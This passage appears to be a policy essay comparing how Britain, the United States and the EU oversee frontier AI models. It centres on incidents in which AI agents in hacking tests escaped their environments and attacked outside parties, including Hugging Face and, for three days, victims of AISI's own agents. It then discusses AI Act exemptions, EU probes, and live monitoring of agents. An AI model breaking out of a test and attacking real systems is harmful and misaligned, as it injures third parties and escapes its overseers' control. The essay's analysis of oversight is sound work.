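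More money would probably have made little difference. AISI had the largest budget of the three bodies, yet that same month its own agents attacked outsiders for three days before anyone noticed. Money buys better tests of the models a government receives. It could also pay for research on safer test environments that companies could copy, but that research would have helped only if OpenAI had used it.

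More staff would have helped only if some of them worked inside OpenAI. An AI Office with 200 people in Brussels would have learned of the attack when OpenAI or Hugging Face told it. A resident inspector would have had the best chance to help before the run began, by asking why a hacking test had any route to the internet and who would be watching it live. The inspector couldn't have pointed out a flaw nobody knew about, and would have depended on OpenAI's own monitoring once the agents were out. The likely benefit would have been a smaller incident or an earlier warning to the victims.

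**More power** is the most interesting possibility, because the EU gained a lot of it on 2 August, just over three weeks after the attack began. But the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The New York Times therefore called the Hugging Face case a murky area for enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### Does the AI Act reach a test that goes wrong?

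The European Commission thinks it can oversee frontier models. Punto Informatico reported that, according to one official, the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Under this reading, the Commission can act after a model escapes but has no rules to enforce before then.

In Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, people familiar with the Commission's plans offer a broader theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this theory some support. As KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* points out, it requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that come from developing them. That duty would mean little if it began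 only at release. But the companies can reply that the law has a specific exemption for testing, which must have some effect.

Whether the models had been released may also matter. Stan reported that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, which she described as the company's flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU by 9 July, the exemption for activity before release would be hard to apply to it, and OpenAI's defence would have to rest on the other model. According to Hardwareluxx, the exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether an accidental attack on a real company counts as such testing, though the phrase seems to refer to planned trials.

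A court may eventually have to settle this. Meanwhile, the Commission has been collecting facts. Virkkunen said it had sent both companies specific questions on Friday 6 November, almost four months after the attack began. The questions covered how many incidents there had been, whether they affected anyone in Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. Bloomberg dates the Commission's approach to October, perhaps because it counts an earlier letter. The Commission received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. OpenAI launched three new models between the attack and the specific questions.

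Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. Opening a case within about five months would be a respectable pace by EU standards. Christoph notes that the Commission moved against X within months of gaining its powers over large platforms, and that none of the early platform cases produced a fine in the first year.

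The power to fine could still prevent incidents by making carelessness expensive. For a company with $30 billion in annual sales, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $900 million, enough to pay many engineers to monitor test environments. The threat would work only if companies believed that the law covered internal testing, so the proceedings may matter more for settling that question than for the size of any penalty.

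### Seeing inside the company before release

Most government testing begins when a developer hands over a nearly finished model. By then the company's staff may have used the model for weeks or months to write software, run experiments or test its hacking skills. A government that tests only at this stage can't know what happened earlier unless someone tells it.

EU law requires providers to notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission, and the AI Office has held technical talks with them about risk since 2025. The office should at least know from these notifications which companies to question, though not what is happening in their laboratories.

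Employees could give the European Commission more information. It has opened a confidential channel for technology workers to report wrongdoing, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Reports from insiders cost very little and cover places that have no inspector, but they depend on people who may fear for their jobs.

American states are building similar oversight. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents promptly. The state's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce it. Together with laws in California and Illinois, the act has created a de facto national standard for reporting, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

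Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that a few states have filed or are considering cases over AI agents that broke into other people's websites. They have generally relied on consumer protection law, which wasn't written for this but has no exemption for AI research. New York's ASSET unit is hiring lawyers, so it will need someone else to explain what an agent did. CAISI would be an obvious choice, but H.R. 9363 would forbid states from using the information a company gives the center to regulate that company's related activities.

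The Hugging Face case shows that companies can report only what they notice. A useful rule would therefore also require live monitoring of agents in risky tests, with records that an inspector can examine later. Anthropic could search its old runs only because it had kept them.

### Knowing, judging and stopping, by government

Britain is best at finding out what frontier models can do. AISI gets unreleased models from several developers and produces results that the country's cyber agency uses. Its knowledge is strongest on hacking, and it has published much less on biology. It can lose access when a developer or the US government objects. Ministers decide whether the risks are acceptable, but they have never announced a level of risk they would refuse to accept. No British law lets the government order a frontier developer to change a model, so it would have to rely on persuasion to stop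 one.

**The United States** is strongest at stopping models. Its government has restricted two frontier models, and the leading developers are within its jurisdiction. CAISI appears to know a good deal from its 40 or more evaluations, but few people can see the results. The country is weakest at judging models, because advisers bargained over the Mythos decision without a published standard. Congress may change this. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys reported in a Financial Times article that Uuk summarised.

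The EU is the only one of the three with a single office that can legally demand information, test a model and prepare an order against it. But the office still learns about models mainly from documents and letters, and it doesn't seem to have tested a closed model under its new powers. Under the code of practice, companies propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, so the office will mostly judge whether those criteria are good enough.

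| Government | Knowing | Judging | Changing or stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (AISI) | Strong on hacking, with the consent of developers | Ministers decide; no stated limit | No legal power |
| United States (CAISI) | Probably fairly strong, mostly secret | White House decides; no published standard | None at CAISI; export controls elsewhere in the Commerce Department |
| European Union (AI Office) | Weak so far; documents on demand | Legal duties, but companies propose the criteria | Strong on paper, within the EU market; unused |

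The sceptic is therefore right that no government fully oversees frontier models, but the shortage of staff is the easiest problem to fix. Britain would need a law, which its ministers have been slow to pursue. The United States would have to connect its testers to the officials who can act on their findings. The EU has the law but lacks experience, which it could start to gain by using its power to test a model already on the market, where nobody can invoke the research exemption.
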